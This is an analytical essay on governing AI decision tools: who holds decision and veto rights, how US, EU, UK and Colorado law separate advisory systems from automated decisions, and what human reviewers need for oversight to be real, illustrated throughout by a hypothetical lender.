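The US government sets out these powers in unusual detail. Memo M-25-21 from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), gave every agency 60 days to name a chief AI officer and large agencies 90 days to convene an AI governance board. The deputy secretary or an equivalent chairs the board, the chief AI officer is vice-chair, and the members include people responsible for IT, budget, law, privacy and civil rights. Both arrangements continue policy from the Biden administration. At least 57 agencies had a chief AI officer by July 2024, according to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*.

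The strictest rules cover "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on matters such as civil rights, health or access to credit. Vought distributes the decisions about it like this:

- An agency official can find that a use on the list of presumed high-impact purposes does not meet the definition, but has to document this for the chief AI officer, who can reverse the finding.
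- Somebody in the agency who took no part in development reviews the impact assessment.
- A named individual signs to accept the risk, and must first receive the reviewer's comments.
- Only the chief AI officer can waive a safeguard. The officer cannot delegate this power and has to report each waiver to OMB within 30 days.
- The agency must stop using a high-impact system that lacks the required safeguards, unless the officer has waived them. Small, short pilots are exempt if the officer certifies them.

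The signature is the most useful part of this design because the person who signed cannot easily claim later to have been unaware of a weakness the reviewer pointed out. Vought wants this decision made at the lowest appropriate level, preferably by the official who is accountable for the results of the work. These officials understand how the system is used, but they are often also the people who most want it running.

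The chief AI officer faces a similar conflict, having to both promote AI and oversee compliance. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, quotes a White House fact sheet that describes the officers as "change agents and AI advocates". Because they alone can waive safeguards, someone else needs to monitor their waivers. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* mentions a waiver at the Department of Energy, where the chief AI officer had waived the independent review of a tool that searches documents for lessons learned. The department did not class the tool as high-impact.

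Most of these powers apply only if someone decides that a tool is high-impact. Vought states that a use can be high-impact whether or not a human oversees the decision. In August 2026, while the memorandum was still in force, the director of the government's personnel office applied it to recruitment in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (Kupor, 2026). Kupor advised that AI that summarises applicants' documents is generally not a principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the record. If officials merely approve the output, the agency must treat the use as high-impact.

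Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, welcomed the clear instructions but objected to part of the reasoning. In FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026), Anex-Ries argued that a tool can strongly affect an outcome and still escape the safeguards because it does not make the decision directly. The objection would be much weaker if chief AI officers applied the lender's rule for risk ratings and accepted a "not high-impact" finding only with evidence that review changes outcomes.

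### A corporate case: IBM

IBM's *What should an AI ethics governance framework look like?* describes the company's mixed structure, which has three main levels. Each business unit has "focal points", employees who assess the ethical risks of individual uses, reduce them where they can and forward projects to a central board. IBM's head of AI ethics and its chief privacy and trust officer co-chaired the board. A committee of IBM's most senior leaders oversees the board and helps set the company's risk tolerance. IBM now calls the board the IBM Responsible Technology Board.

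The focal points exist because one board could not oversee more than 345,000 employees in over 175 countries, as Santa Clara University's *3 lessons from IBM on designing responsible ethical AI* explains. The arrangement keeps small questions away from the board, but the focal points work for the same business units whose projects they assess. If a focal point decides not to forward a project, the board may never learn of it. A company that copied this structure could have its board review the assessments of a few randomly chosen unforwarded projects each quarter.

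IBM has described the board as defining, maintaining and advising on policy, and elsewhere as supporting a central process of review and decision-making. A smaller company borrowing the model should settle whether its board advises or decides before the first dispute. Microsoft relies more on seniority. Its president and its chief technology officer lead a Responsible AI Council, which the company describes as a forum for business leaders and people from research, policy and engineering. A committee of the board of directors oversees the programme. With two such senior executives leading it, the council may hardly need a formal veto, but its members may find it harder to challenge a product those executives want.

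### Ethics boards without binding power

Some companies add an ethics board, often made up of outsiders. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) discusses how such a board at a company that develops AI could advise the directors, review new models before release, interpret the company's principles or take reports from whistleblowers. Most of the paper's design questions would also apply to a lender.

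They compare boards inside and outside the company. Employees on an internal board get information more easily, but senior management can dissolve the board or punish members who object. An external board is more independent, and a contract can make its decisions binding. Even then, the board cannot force the company to comply, and the worst legal consequence for the company is liability for breach of contract. The only board they knew of with binding powers was Meta's Oversight Board, which can overrule the company on what stays on Facebook and Instagram. Meta funds the board through a trust several years in advance, so that the company cannot easily use the money as leverage.

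Google's Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, announced in 2019, had eight members and planned to meet four times a year. Two of the appointments led to petitions among Google's employees, another member resigned in protest, and Google closed the council a week after announcing it. The council failed because of who chose its members, and how. Its failure is often blamed on a lack of power, but it had hardly any chance to give advice, and a veto would not have saved it. Schuett and colleagues suggest a separate formation committee to choose members.

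Axon, which makes Tasers, is a better test. Its ethics board had eleven members, held two official meetings a year, and had worked for three years, publishing annual reports. In 2022 Axon announced plans for Taser-carrying drones for use in schools without first consulting the board. Nine members resigned publicly, which effectively ended the board.

The Axon case shows that an advisory board can lose its influence before a veto becomes relevant. A board cannot veto proposals it never sees, and a right to see them early has some value even without a veto. The board therefore needs a written rule on what the company must bring to it and when. It also needs a way to learn about plans the company does not bring, such as regular contact with employees.

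An advisory board can be useful even without legal power. Schuett and colleagues argue that it can still publish its view, and that its members can threaten to resign. Employees and shareholders may then support the board. The Axon members made such a threat, and people outside the company learned of the dispute because the members resigned publicly. An advisory board can also give directors a view that management has not filtered, and add a layer of defence.

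These benefits depend on the board being free to publish and on someone with power listening to it. An extra layer of oversight can do harm if other teams assess risks less thoroughly because they expect the board to catch them. Members can also resign in protest only once. For the lender, an outside member on the governance committee, with the right to write directly to the board of directors, would probably bring most of the benefit at much lower cost.

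### Decision rights at the lender

The lender can now assign its decisions. "Can block" in the table means that the decision does not take effect while that person objects.

| Decision | Who decides | Who can block it | Who must hear of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve the launch | Accountable executive | Validator, legal staff | Governance committee |
| Change the cut-off | Credit committee | Validator, until results by district are ready | System owner, reviewers |
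| Change the screen or the minutes per file | System owner | Governance committee | Validator |
| Suspend the tool | System owner or chief risk officer, each acting alone | Nobody | Accountable executive, the same day |
| Restart it | Accountable executive | Validator | Governance committee |
| Accept the remaining risk | Accountable executive, or the board of directors if the risk exceeds its limits | Chief risk officer, by referring it to the board | Internal audit |
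| Override one recommendation | Reviewer | Nobody | System owner, through the decision log |

Suspending the tool is deliberately easier than restarting it, because a needless suspension causes some days of delay, while a faulty tool can refuse hundreds of people in that time. Two people can each suspend it independently because the system owner reports to the head of lending, who may not want the interruption.

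The right to suspend the system is of little use unless the lender has planned how to review files without it, because two reviewers cannot read them all. The lender could suspend only the refusals and have people reread those files, about 4,000 a month. It would need four or five staff for this, whom it could borrow from other departments and train in advance. If a fault produced wrong approvals, the lender would have to hold the approvals instead and would need more people.

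Accepting the remaining risk is a separate decision from approving the launch, even when the same executive makes both. The validator might report that the tool passes its tests but is unreliable for people with less than a year of bank records. The executive can exclude those applicants from the tool, pay for a longer review of their files, or sign a statement that the lender accepts the errors. It is much harder to sign such a specific statement carelessly than to approve a forty-page report carelessly.

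The row on the cut-off closes an easily missed gap. Suppose the lender had written only that "the credit committee sets the cut-off" and "the system owner monitors the tool". The committee, worried about losses, lowers the cut-off from 6 to 5 per cent. Monthly refusals rise from 4,000 to 4,600 overall, and from 400 to 550 in one district with 1,000 applications a month.

The committee assumes that the system owner will check the effect on each district, because that is monitoring. The system owner assumes that the committee checked it before choosing the number. Nobody calls the validator, because the model has not changed. At the end of the month the system owner sees the 550 refusals and assumes they follow the committee's policy. The committee meets quarterly and receives only the totals. After three months the lender has refused 450 more people in that district than it would have under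 the old cut-off. Nobody has decided whether these extra refusals are justified, though some may be.

According to Schuett, one cause of gaps in risk coverage is that two teams can each wrongly believe the other is dealing with a risk. Each person at the lender followed the written rules, so more training would not have helped. The lender can set the software to reject a new cut-off until the record contains the validator's results for each district and the name of the committee member who read them.

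## When does the law treat a system as only giving advice?

Calling a tool "advisory" can reduce an organisation's legal duties as well as its internal risk rating. Clinical software can escape regulation as a medical device, and a lender can avoid the rules on automated refusals, if the software only informs a decision that somebody else makes. Organisations write these descriptions themselves, so lawmakers have set conditions for accepting them. The conditions are of four kinds:

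- **Intended use:** what the developer designed and marketed the software to do, as in US law on clinical software.
- **Weight in practice:** how closely the people who receive the output follow it, as in the European Union's data protection law.
- **Human part:** whether a person took a real part in the decision, as in UK data protection law.
- **Influence:** whether the output affected the result, even though a person decided, as in a new Colorado statute.

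The same loan tool can count as advice under one of these tests and as a decision under another.

### Intended use: clinical software in the United States

In 2016 Congress removed some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates devices, explains its reading of the exclusion in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). Software has to meet all four of these criteria:

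1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory test devices, or patterns such as a heart trace.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, a single blood result or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional, or gives that person recommendations, in preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease. Software that advises patients fails.
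4. It enables the professional to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on it.

The fourth criterion is the most important for separating advice from a decision. To meet it, the FDA recommends that developers identify the intended users and patients, list the data the software needs, and explain in plain language how they built and tested it. For each patient, the software should also show the relevant facts and any missing data. The guidance is not binding, so developers can use another method if it lets the professional check the reasoning.

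The FDA can class software as a device even when it is carefully labelled. One of its examples is software that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. The developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinics and clearly states its purpose, users and patients, and the decision is not urgent. The FDA still classes it as a device because the doctor cannot see which information the software took from the record, whether the developer tested it on separate data, or which variables mattered most.

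The FDA revised the guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it with a minor correction on 29 January. The law firm Cooley describes the main changes in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*. Under the 2022 version, software had to offer more than one recommendation to stay outside device regulation. The FDA now intends not to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The National Law Review notes that the FDA has not explained how it will judge whether only one option is appropriate, so a developer who relies on this concession takes some risk.

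The FDA is also more lenient with risk scores. Software that predicts a patient's risk of future heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test can qualify for this leniency. If the same software predicts the risk for the next 24 hours, it remains a device.

The FDA now considers urgency mainly under the fourth criterion, although some of its examples still mention urgency under the third. It reasons that a professional making a critical, time-sensitive decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation. It also considers automation bias worse when action is urgent, and has moved its discussion of that bias to the fourth criterion.

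Cooley calls this point controversial because doctors routinely make urgent decisions and the FDA supports its concern with a single 2004 article from an aerospace institute. The criticism of the evidence is fair, but lack of time is a stronger argument for the FDA's position, since people can't check a system's reasons without time to read them.

Suppose a hospital uses software that reads patients' records and sounds an alarm when it detects likely sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The criteria apply as follows.

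| Criterion | The sepsis alarm | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No images, signals or patterns | Reads single blood results and temperatures from routine checks | Meets it, but would fail if it analysed hourly pulse and oxygen readings |
| Medical information | Uses laboratory results, symptoms and diagnoses | Meets it |
| Recommendations to a professional | Tells a nurse or doctor that this patient probably has sepsis | Fails, because the alarm is a specific diagnostic output |
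| Independent review of the basis | Calls for action within minutes | Fails, even if the screen lists the reasons |

The FDA lists almost exactly this tool among its examples of devices, and the classification holds even though a doctor still decides whether to treat the patient. It puts the software under FDA oversight, which can include review before it goes on sale, but does not in itself stop the hospital from using the alarm. Software that suggested one suitable antibiotic from the patient's symptoms and previous prescriptions could fall outside the definition of a device.

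This test is weak because it concerns the developer's intentions and design. In its examples of software that passes, the FDA expects the intended user to have enough time and training. If a hospital later gives its doctors thirty seconds to accept or reject each antibiotic recommendation, the software is still the same and its legal status appears to be too.

### Weight in practice: the SCHUFA judgment

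Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects, such as refusing credit. An organisation can still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it or if the person explicitly consents. The organisation must then meet further duties, including giving people meaningful information about the logic involved.

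In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on whether a credit score could itself be such a decision. Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) sets out the facts. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told her the score was 85.96 per cent and described its method in general terms, but withheld the rest as a business secret. SCHUFA does not lend money and had no contract with her, so it could plausibly present the score as mere information for the bank.

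The Court rejected that view for two reasons. First, the score effectively settled the application, because the German court that referred the case had found that banks draw "strongly" on the score and almost always refuse applicants with a low one. Second, counting only the bank's refusal as a decision would have left a gap in protection. The applicant could not have required SCHUFA to explain the score, and the bank could not have explained a figure it had not calculated.

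The judgment makes it harder to divide a decision between two companies so that neither has to explain it. But it means that the same score can be a decision when one bank uses it and only information when another does. A credit agency has to tell people about automated decisions before it processes their data, when it may not yet know how its customers will use the score. Verfassungsblog suggests treating all credit agencies' scores as decisions, and points to the US Fair Credit Reporting Act, under which consumers can obtain their scores however a business later uses them.

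Suppose the lender buys its default estimates from an outside provider. The lender's staff override 1 per cent of recommendations, or about 100 a month. Even if every override turned a recommended refusal into an approval, the lender would still follow more than 97 per cent of the recommended refusals. That looks very much like "almost all cases", so the provider's estimate could itself be an automated decision.

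The SCHUFA judgment does not settle the position of a lender that builds its own tool, because no second company is involved. The lender would have to show that its staff really decide. A court that followed the judgment's reasoning would probably look at how often staff follow the recommendation, and would give little weight to the word "advisory" in the lender's policy. A high rate of agreement would not be conclusive, because a careful reviewer would also agree with a very accurate tool most of the time.

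### The human part: the United Kingdom

UK law has moved away from the European text. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which apply from 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes this as a change from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system based on safeguards.

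The new articles apply to a significant decision about a person if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Parliament did not settle in detail what makes involvement meaningful, so much depends on the regulator's interpretation. According to ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a draft dated 31 March 2026, the person should:

- review the decision at a point when this can still affect the outcome
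- have the authority and discretion to change it
- have the training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks
- take account of the relevant data behind the decision.

The ICO expects meaningful human involvement in every case. Occasional spot checks are not enough, because unchecked decisions have no human involvement. Designing the system or typing in the data does not count either. The organisation should also record what the reviewer did. In one ICO example of meaningful involvement, an automated clock shows that an employee has repeatedly arrived late, and a manager reviews the data before issuing a warning.

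The draft excludes systems that only apply a rule set by a person, such as a shop's list of accepted payment cards. This exclusion probably does not cover the lender's tool. The lender's credit committee set the 6 per cent cut-off, but the 7 per cent estimate for the applicant who wanted a van comes from an evaluation of personal data, which the ICO treats as the mark of a decision by the system.

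Failing the test doesn't make the lender's refusals unlawful, but the lender would have to give applicants information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The restrictions are tighter if a fully automated decision relies even partly on sensitive data, such as data about health or religion. The decision then needs either explicit consent, or a contractual or legal basis combined with a substantial public interest. The lender could trigger these restrictions unexpectedly, because six months of bank transactions may include payments to a clinic or a church.

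The consultation on the draft closed on 29 May 2026, according to Freeths' *ICO consults on updated automated decision making and profiling guidance*. The ICO does not seem to have published a final version since. It plans to withdraw its previous guidance only when the final version is published, and to draw on the new text for a statutory code of practice. The articles are already law. A lender can use the draft as a guide to the regulator's thinking, but its wording may change.

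### Influence: Colorado

Colorado passed the first comprehensive US state law on AI in 2024. In May 2026, before the law's main duties had taken effect, the state replaced it with the narrower Senate Bill 26-189. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* explains that the new law drops the requirements for risk management and impact assessments and mainly requires that people be told about automated tools. The new law applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027 in areas such as lending, employment, insurance and health care.

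The law covers a tool that "materially influences" one of these decisions. Under the definition quoted in the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), the tool's output must be more than a minimal ("de minimis") factor in the decision and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking, scoring or recommending. The law can still cover a tool when a human makes the decision. Byte Back (2026), a law firm's blog, contrasts this with California's rules, which cover technology that substantially or completely replaces human decision-making.

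Someone still has to decide what counts as minimal. In August 2026 the state's attorney general, who heads the Department of Law, proposed two alternatives:

| | Standard 1 | Standard 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A minimal factor is one that | has only a trifling or incidental effect | is not a substantial factor |
| Evidence that matters | whether the person saw the output first, saw the primary evidence and judged independently | whether the person analysed other information, had the knowledge and authority to decide, and gave that information much more weight |
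| A reviewer could help to show this by | recording a decision before seeing the output | documenting an independent analysis of the file |

Both versions presumed that the output influenced the decision if it concerned the applicant, the decision-maker reviewed it before or while deciding, and the decision was consistent with it. The organisation could rebut this presumption with evidence. Byte Back thought that businesses would find it easier to escape the law under Standard 2.

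*Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written for the US Chamber of Commerce, reports that the attorney general chose Standard 2 in a revised draft of 6 October. That draft keeps the presumption, but an organisation can rebut it by showing an independent review of substantial information, a hard cut-off that it applies consistently, or other evidence from the time of the decision. A rule such as "no loans to anyone under 18" might help, but the lender's 6 per cent cut-off probably would not, because the lender applies it to the tool's own estimate.

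Regardless of the presumption, the statute excludes software that people use solely to summarise, organise, translate, draft or route information for human review. A loan officer who pastes bank statements into a chatbot and asks for a summary could therefore fall outside the law, even if the summary leaves out a fact that would have changed the decision.

A lender covered by the law must disclose that it uses the tool, which it can do through a prominent public notice. If it refuses an applicant or offers materially worse terms, it has 30 days to explain the decision and the tool's role in it. The applicant can have incorrect data corrected and, where commercially reasonable, can ask for meaningful human review. Creditors that already send notices under federal credit law may be able to adapt them instead of sending a second letter. Under the August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's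 *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), a reason such as "internal standards" is too vague, while "credit score and length of employment" is specific enough. The lender's control on refusal letters would already meet much of this requirement.

The attorney general must adopt certain rules before 1 January 2027 and held a hearing on the draft on 26 October 2026, but does not appear to have published a final text by early December. Byte Back stresses that the statute's duties apply from January regardless. Crenshaw asked for at least twelve months after publication of the final rules, but the attorney general had said only that enforcement would focus on "egregious and intentional violations".

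The other matter is a lawsuit that the AI company xAI filed against the 2024 law in April 2026. The US Justice Department moved to join the case on xAI's side, and three days later the court approved a pause in enforcement that xAI and Colorado's attorney general had requested. The order also covers any replacement law passed in the same legislative session. It prevents the attorney general from acting on violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's planned request for an injunction. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported that the pause was still in place on 8 October. According to the National Law Review, many of xAI's claims are moot because the new law no longer contains the duties on algorithmic discrimination at the centre of the case. A lender could therefore be bound by the statute in January while nobody can enforce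 it, since only the attorney general has that power.

### The EU AI Act: a list, an exemption and an exception

The EU's AI Act classifies systems mainly by their intended use. An annex lists high-risk purposes, including evaluating individuals' creditworthiness. High-risk status brings duties in areas such as data, documentation and human oversight. Article 14 covers the design of oversight, and Article 26 covers the duties of deployers.

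Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm, including because it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. The exemption is open to systems that do one of four things, which at the lender might look like this:

- perform a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents by type
- improve the result of work that a person has already completed, such as polishing a letter that a loan officer wrote
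- detect departures from earlier patterns of decisions, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews the findings
- prepare for an assessment, such as translating an applicant's foreign bank statements.

A provider that relies on the exemption must document its assessment. The exemption does not cover listed systems that profile people, which are always high-risk. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate things about a person, including their economic situation or reliability. Estimating whether someone will repay a loan is profiling, so the lender's tool is high-risk however long its reviewers spend on each file.

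The lender has more time than it once expected, because Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the requirements for the listed high-risk purposes from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports. For AI in products already covered by EU safety legislation, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. A system already on the market before 2 December 2027 has to meet the high-risk requirements only if someone substantially modifies it after that date, but systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030.

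This gives lenders an incentive to put a loan tool into service early and change it as little as possible afterwards. Applicants could be harmed if a lender postponed a needed repair to avoid the new duties. Colorado avoids the problem by applying its law to decisions made after the starting date, regardless of the tool's age.

### One tool, four answers

Suppose the lender operates in all three places, buys its tool from a provider and lends to individuals. The table compares a reviewer who accepts a pre-filled recommendation within two minutes with one who spends ten minutes on the bank records, forms a view and writes down the reasons. The times stand for the quality of the review, because none of these laws sets a minimum number of minutes.

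| Law | What matters | Two-minute review | Ten-minute review | Main consequence if the law applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU GDPR, Article 22 | How strongly the lender draws on the score | Probably an automated decision | Probably not, if the records show that other evidence counts | Needs an exception, and an explanation of the logic |
| EU AI Act, Article 6 | Listed purpose and profiling | High-risk | High-risk | Duties for provider and deployer, from 2 December 2027 for new or substantially modified systems |
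| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | Meaningful human involvement in each decision | Probably an automated decision | Probably not | Information, representations, human intervention and a right to contest |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | Whether the output materially influenced the outcome | Covered | Presumed covered if the result matches, but the lender can rebut this | Notices, correction of data and human review after a refusal |

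Better human review changes the likely answer under the GDPR and in the United Kingdom. It may also change the answer in Colorado, where the lender needs evidence about the individual decision, but it does not affect classification under the AI Act. Stating that "our staff make every decision" cannot settle the lender's position under any of these laws.

### Too broad, or too easy to avoid?

Business groups object that an influence test covers almost everything. CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, argued that Colorado's threshold is much lower than California's. Crenshaw argues more precisely that the presumption treats correlation as causation. The presumption applies even when a trained reviewer independently reaches the same answer as the tool, which is more likely if the tool is accurate.

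The lender's figures show how large this effect could be. Staff agreed with the tool in 88 per cent of cases in the blind comparison and 99 per cent in ordinary work. On 10,000 applications, the presumption would therefore cover 9,900 decisions, although the tool seems to have changed the result in only about 1,100 of them. Staff would have reached the same answer alone in the other 8,800.

Crenshaw is right about the overreach, but narrowing the presumption would not be simple. Nobody can tell from a single file whether it is one of the 1,100, and even that total is an estimate based on a blind comparison that only the lender can run. An applicant who had to prove influence would nearly always lose. It is reasonable to place the burden on the lender, which holds the records, particularly when a wrong presumption leads to a notice and a second look at a refusal.

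Consumer groups have the opposite complaint. EPIC, a digital rights organisation, and two other groups argued in October that the draft rules would let organisations "continue to avoid responsibility". Standard 2 gives them some grounds for concern. A lender can document a reviewer's authority and subject knowledge in a job description without showing that the reviewer used either on a particular file. The rule would be stronger if the lender also had to produce a note, made at the time, of what other information the reviewer relied on.

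The usual objection to an intended-use test, that it rewards labels, is only partly true. In the FDA's mammogram example, the developer had written a good label but still failed for lack of usable information. Unlike the test in SCHUFA, an intended-use test also lets a developer find out which rules apply before selling the software, which matters a great deal when the consequence may be months of regulatory review. But it ignores what happens after the sale, when much of the difference between advice and a decision arises in the customer's workflow.

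The AI Act's rule on profiling avoids both difficulties for tools like the lender's. The provider knows in advance how its system will be classified, and adding a nominal reviewer doesn't change the classification. The rule achieves this by ignoring the quality of human review, so the lender's tool is classified the same way even if the lender reviews its output properly.

Colorado's broader test may end up with a similar weakness. Raising every review from two minutes to ten would take the lender about 1,330 extra hours a month, and it would still have to defend its claim that the law doesn't apply, file by file. If it accepts that the law applies, software can generate most of the notices. If one in twenty of its 4,000 refused applicants asked for human review, at twenty minutes each, those reviews would take about 67 hours. A lender concerned only with cost would send the notices and keep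 the two-minute review.

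## What must a reviewer be able to do for human control to be real?

For human control to be real, a reviewer must know the work, have information beyond the machine's output and the time to use it, be free to reject the recommendation without being penalised, and have a way to get the system stopped. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which a person formally supervises a system but lacks the practical capacity to judge independently. For example, a lender can send the required legal notices and tell applicants that its staff decide, even if staff review each case for only two minutes.

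### What the AI Act requires

The table compares the provider's duties under the AI Act (European Commission, *Article 14*, consolidated text of July 2026) with the deployer's (European Commission, *Article 26*). A lender that builds its own tool has both sets of duties.

| What the reviewer needs | Provider, Article 14 | Deployer, Article 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Enable overseers to understand the system's capacities and limits, and to stay aware of automation bias | Assign people with the necessary competence and training |
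| Information | Enable overseers to interpret the output correctly | Follow the instructions for use, and keep any input data it controls relevant and representative |
| Time | Nothing explicit | Nothing explicit, though "necessary support" could include it |
| Authority to refuse | Enable overseers to disregard, override or reverse the output | Assign people with the necessary authority |
| Freedom from penalty | Nothing explicit | Nothing explicit, though "necessary support" could include it |
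| Power to stop | Include a stop button or similar procedure that halts the system safely | Suspend use and tell the provider or distributor, and the authority, if there is reason to think the system presents a risk |

The provider can build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. Article 26 leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources for carrying them out. A provider could therefore supply clear explanations and a prominent override button, but the lender could assign far too few people to use them. An authority might then conclude that those people lack the necessary support.

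Financial firms that are already subject to internal governance rules under EU financial law meet the AI Act's monitoring duty by following those rules, but they must still assign capable people. An organisational chart shows names and reporting lines but gives no evidence of what those people can do. Even so, IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that teams often treat such a chart as proof of human oversight.

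### Evidence for each condition

A competent reviewer at the lender must be able to decide a loan without the tool, and a training certificate does not establish that ability. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which deals with software that AI builds and tests, recommends scheduled practice without the machine and regular tests on planted faults. The lender could give each reviewer 20 old files a quarter with the recommendation removed, and compare their decisions with those of a panel of senior credit officers. Reviewers also need to know where the tool fails. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), written for the EU's own institutions, includes training on known failures. It also recommends reassessing the oversight procedure after every system update, because an update can make earlier training obsolete.

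The reviewer also needs facts that the model did not use, or at least permission to look for them. The Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft, gives the example of an algorithm that flags a warehouse worker for clocking in late, when the worker had a dentist's appointment that day. The authority warns that the decision may still count as solely automated if assessors cannot consider such facts. The final version of July 2025 also requires assessors to consider all relevant factors beyond the algorithm's inputs, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*.

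The lender's software can log how often reviewers open the bank transactions or phone an applicant. If they do neither in 95 per cent of files, they have little basis for disagreeing with the tool. Asking applicants for more information can have drawbacks, though. A hospital letter would explain the van buyer's two months of low income, but it contains sensitive health data, and the Dutch authority notes that people may experience such requests negatively.

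The lender can find out how much time a review needs by timing competent staff on files without the tool, then comparing the results with the times in its decision log. It should look at the spread as well as the median, because the median could be 12 minutes even if reviews took only two minutes every Friday afternoon. The EDPS also suggests setting a maximum workload per shift and giving reviewers no other tasks during oversight work. More time allows more checks. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reports that AI reviewers, not people, caught a third of planted errors with one look-up and all of them with nine.

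A reviewer's authority to refuse a system's recommendation belongs in the job description, but software settings and records are better evidence that the reviewer has it. If overriding a recommendation needs a manager's approval and accepting one does not, the reviewer cannot refuse independently. The log would also show whether team leaders later reverse overrides. Some governments are starting to legislate on this. According to the World Economic Forum's *Why the future of AI governance depends on human judgment*, a right to human review proposed in Malaysia would require a reviewer with the authority and competence to overrule the machine, while Vietnam bans obstructing the human mechanisms that control AI.

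A low override rate may only mean that the tool is good, so the lender should compare that rate with the tool's measured error rate. If a senior panel finds 5 per cent of recommendations wrong and reviewers override 1 per cent, the reviewers are accepting at least four in five of the wrong recommendations.

Reviewers may also be afraid to use the authority they have. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes Polish job centres where, between 2014 and 2019, advisers could override an algorithm that sorted job seekers into categories. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which tried to recover welfare overpayments, performance targets put the number of debt notices ahead of their accuracy.

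In lending, the penalty for overriding the system is less visible. If a reviewer overrides a refusal and the borrower defaults, the loss is linked to the reviewer's name, but no loss is recorded when a reviewer accepts a wrong refusal. The lender should therefore judge overrides by the reasons recorded at the time, not by how a single loan turned out. It can also check whether reviewers who override often get lower bonuses than equally competent colleagues, and ask reviewers anonymously what they think would happen to them if they overrode a refusal.

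A reviewer who sees the same fault in five files needs a way to stop it affecting more applicants, as well as the right to override each decision. At the lender, only the system owner and the chief risk officer can suspend the tool. The EDPS suggests that operators should have "stop-the-line" authority over the whole system without risk of reprisal. As a compromise, any reviewer could hold all refusal letters for an hour while the system owner investigates, which would delay a few dozen letters at most. The lender can test this with a drill in which a reviewer reports an invented fault and someone times the response.

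### Oversight beyond the single reviewer

Even a reviewer who meets all these conditions sees only one file at a time. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, therefore treat oversight as a separate layer of work around the task. The task layer consists of the job itself, the AI system, any people who use it and the organisation they work in. The oversight layer also has four parts:

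- **Oversight task:** the risks that people should reduce, and the ways in which oversight itself could fail.
- **Technology:** any warning tools, dashboards and logs that help them.
- **Personnel:** who does it, with what skills, authority and intentions.
- **Organisation:** the time, rules, reporting lines and division of work.

They divide oversight further into at least three layers. People in the real-time layer deal with individual outputs before they cause harm, those in the systemic layer look for patterns and change the system, and those in the compliance layer enforce legal and contractual duties. People in every layer monitor, assess the risk, decide and intervene, and can pass a problem to another layer.

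One worked example is software that transcribes recorded job interviews and scores each applicant's fit from 0 to 100 per cent. Poor sound makes the transcripts less accurate, especially for people whose first language is not English, and can lower their scores. A tool monitors transcription errors and sound quality for the hiring manager, who can ignore the score and assess the applicant independently. Without its warnings, a manager with hundreds of applicants might see only a low score. A technician monitors fairness measures across groups and can stop the scoring. Compliance officers assess whether reported problems really are unfair.

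The lender could fill in the same template like this.

| Layer | Oversight task | Technology | Personnel and organisation | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Catch a wrong recommendation before the letter goes out | Warning when bank data are missing or old | Reviewer with enough time, and a senior credit officer on call | Override the recommendation or hold the file |
| Systemic | Find errors that appear only across many files | Dashboard of overrides, repayments and refusals by district | System owner and validator, meeting monthly | Change or suspend the tool |
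| Compliance | Check that the lender meets its legal duties | Decision log and sampled letters | Legal and privacy staff outside the lending department | Require a correction or block the use |

The same person can have a role in both the task layer and the oversight layer. The loan officer has both roles, and they conflict because the officer has to clear the queue but may need to slow it down for oversight.

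Gaube and colleagues tried the template on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, it exposed a risk that two designated overseers would each leave the work to the other. But team members completed these examples themselves, so the exercise shows that people can use the template, not that it reduces harm.

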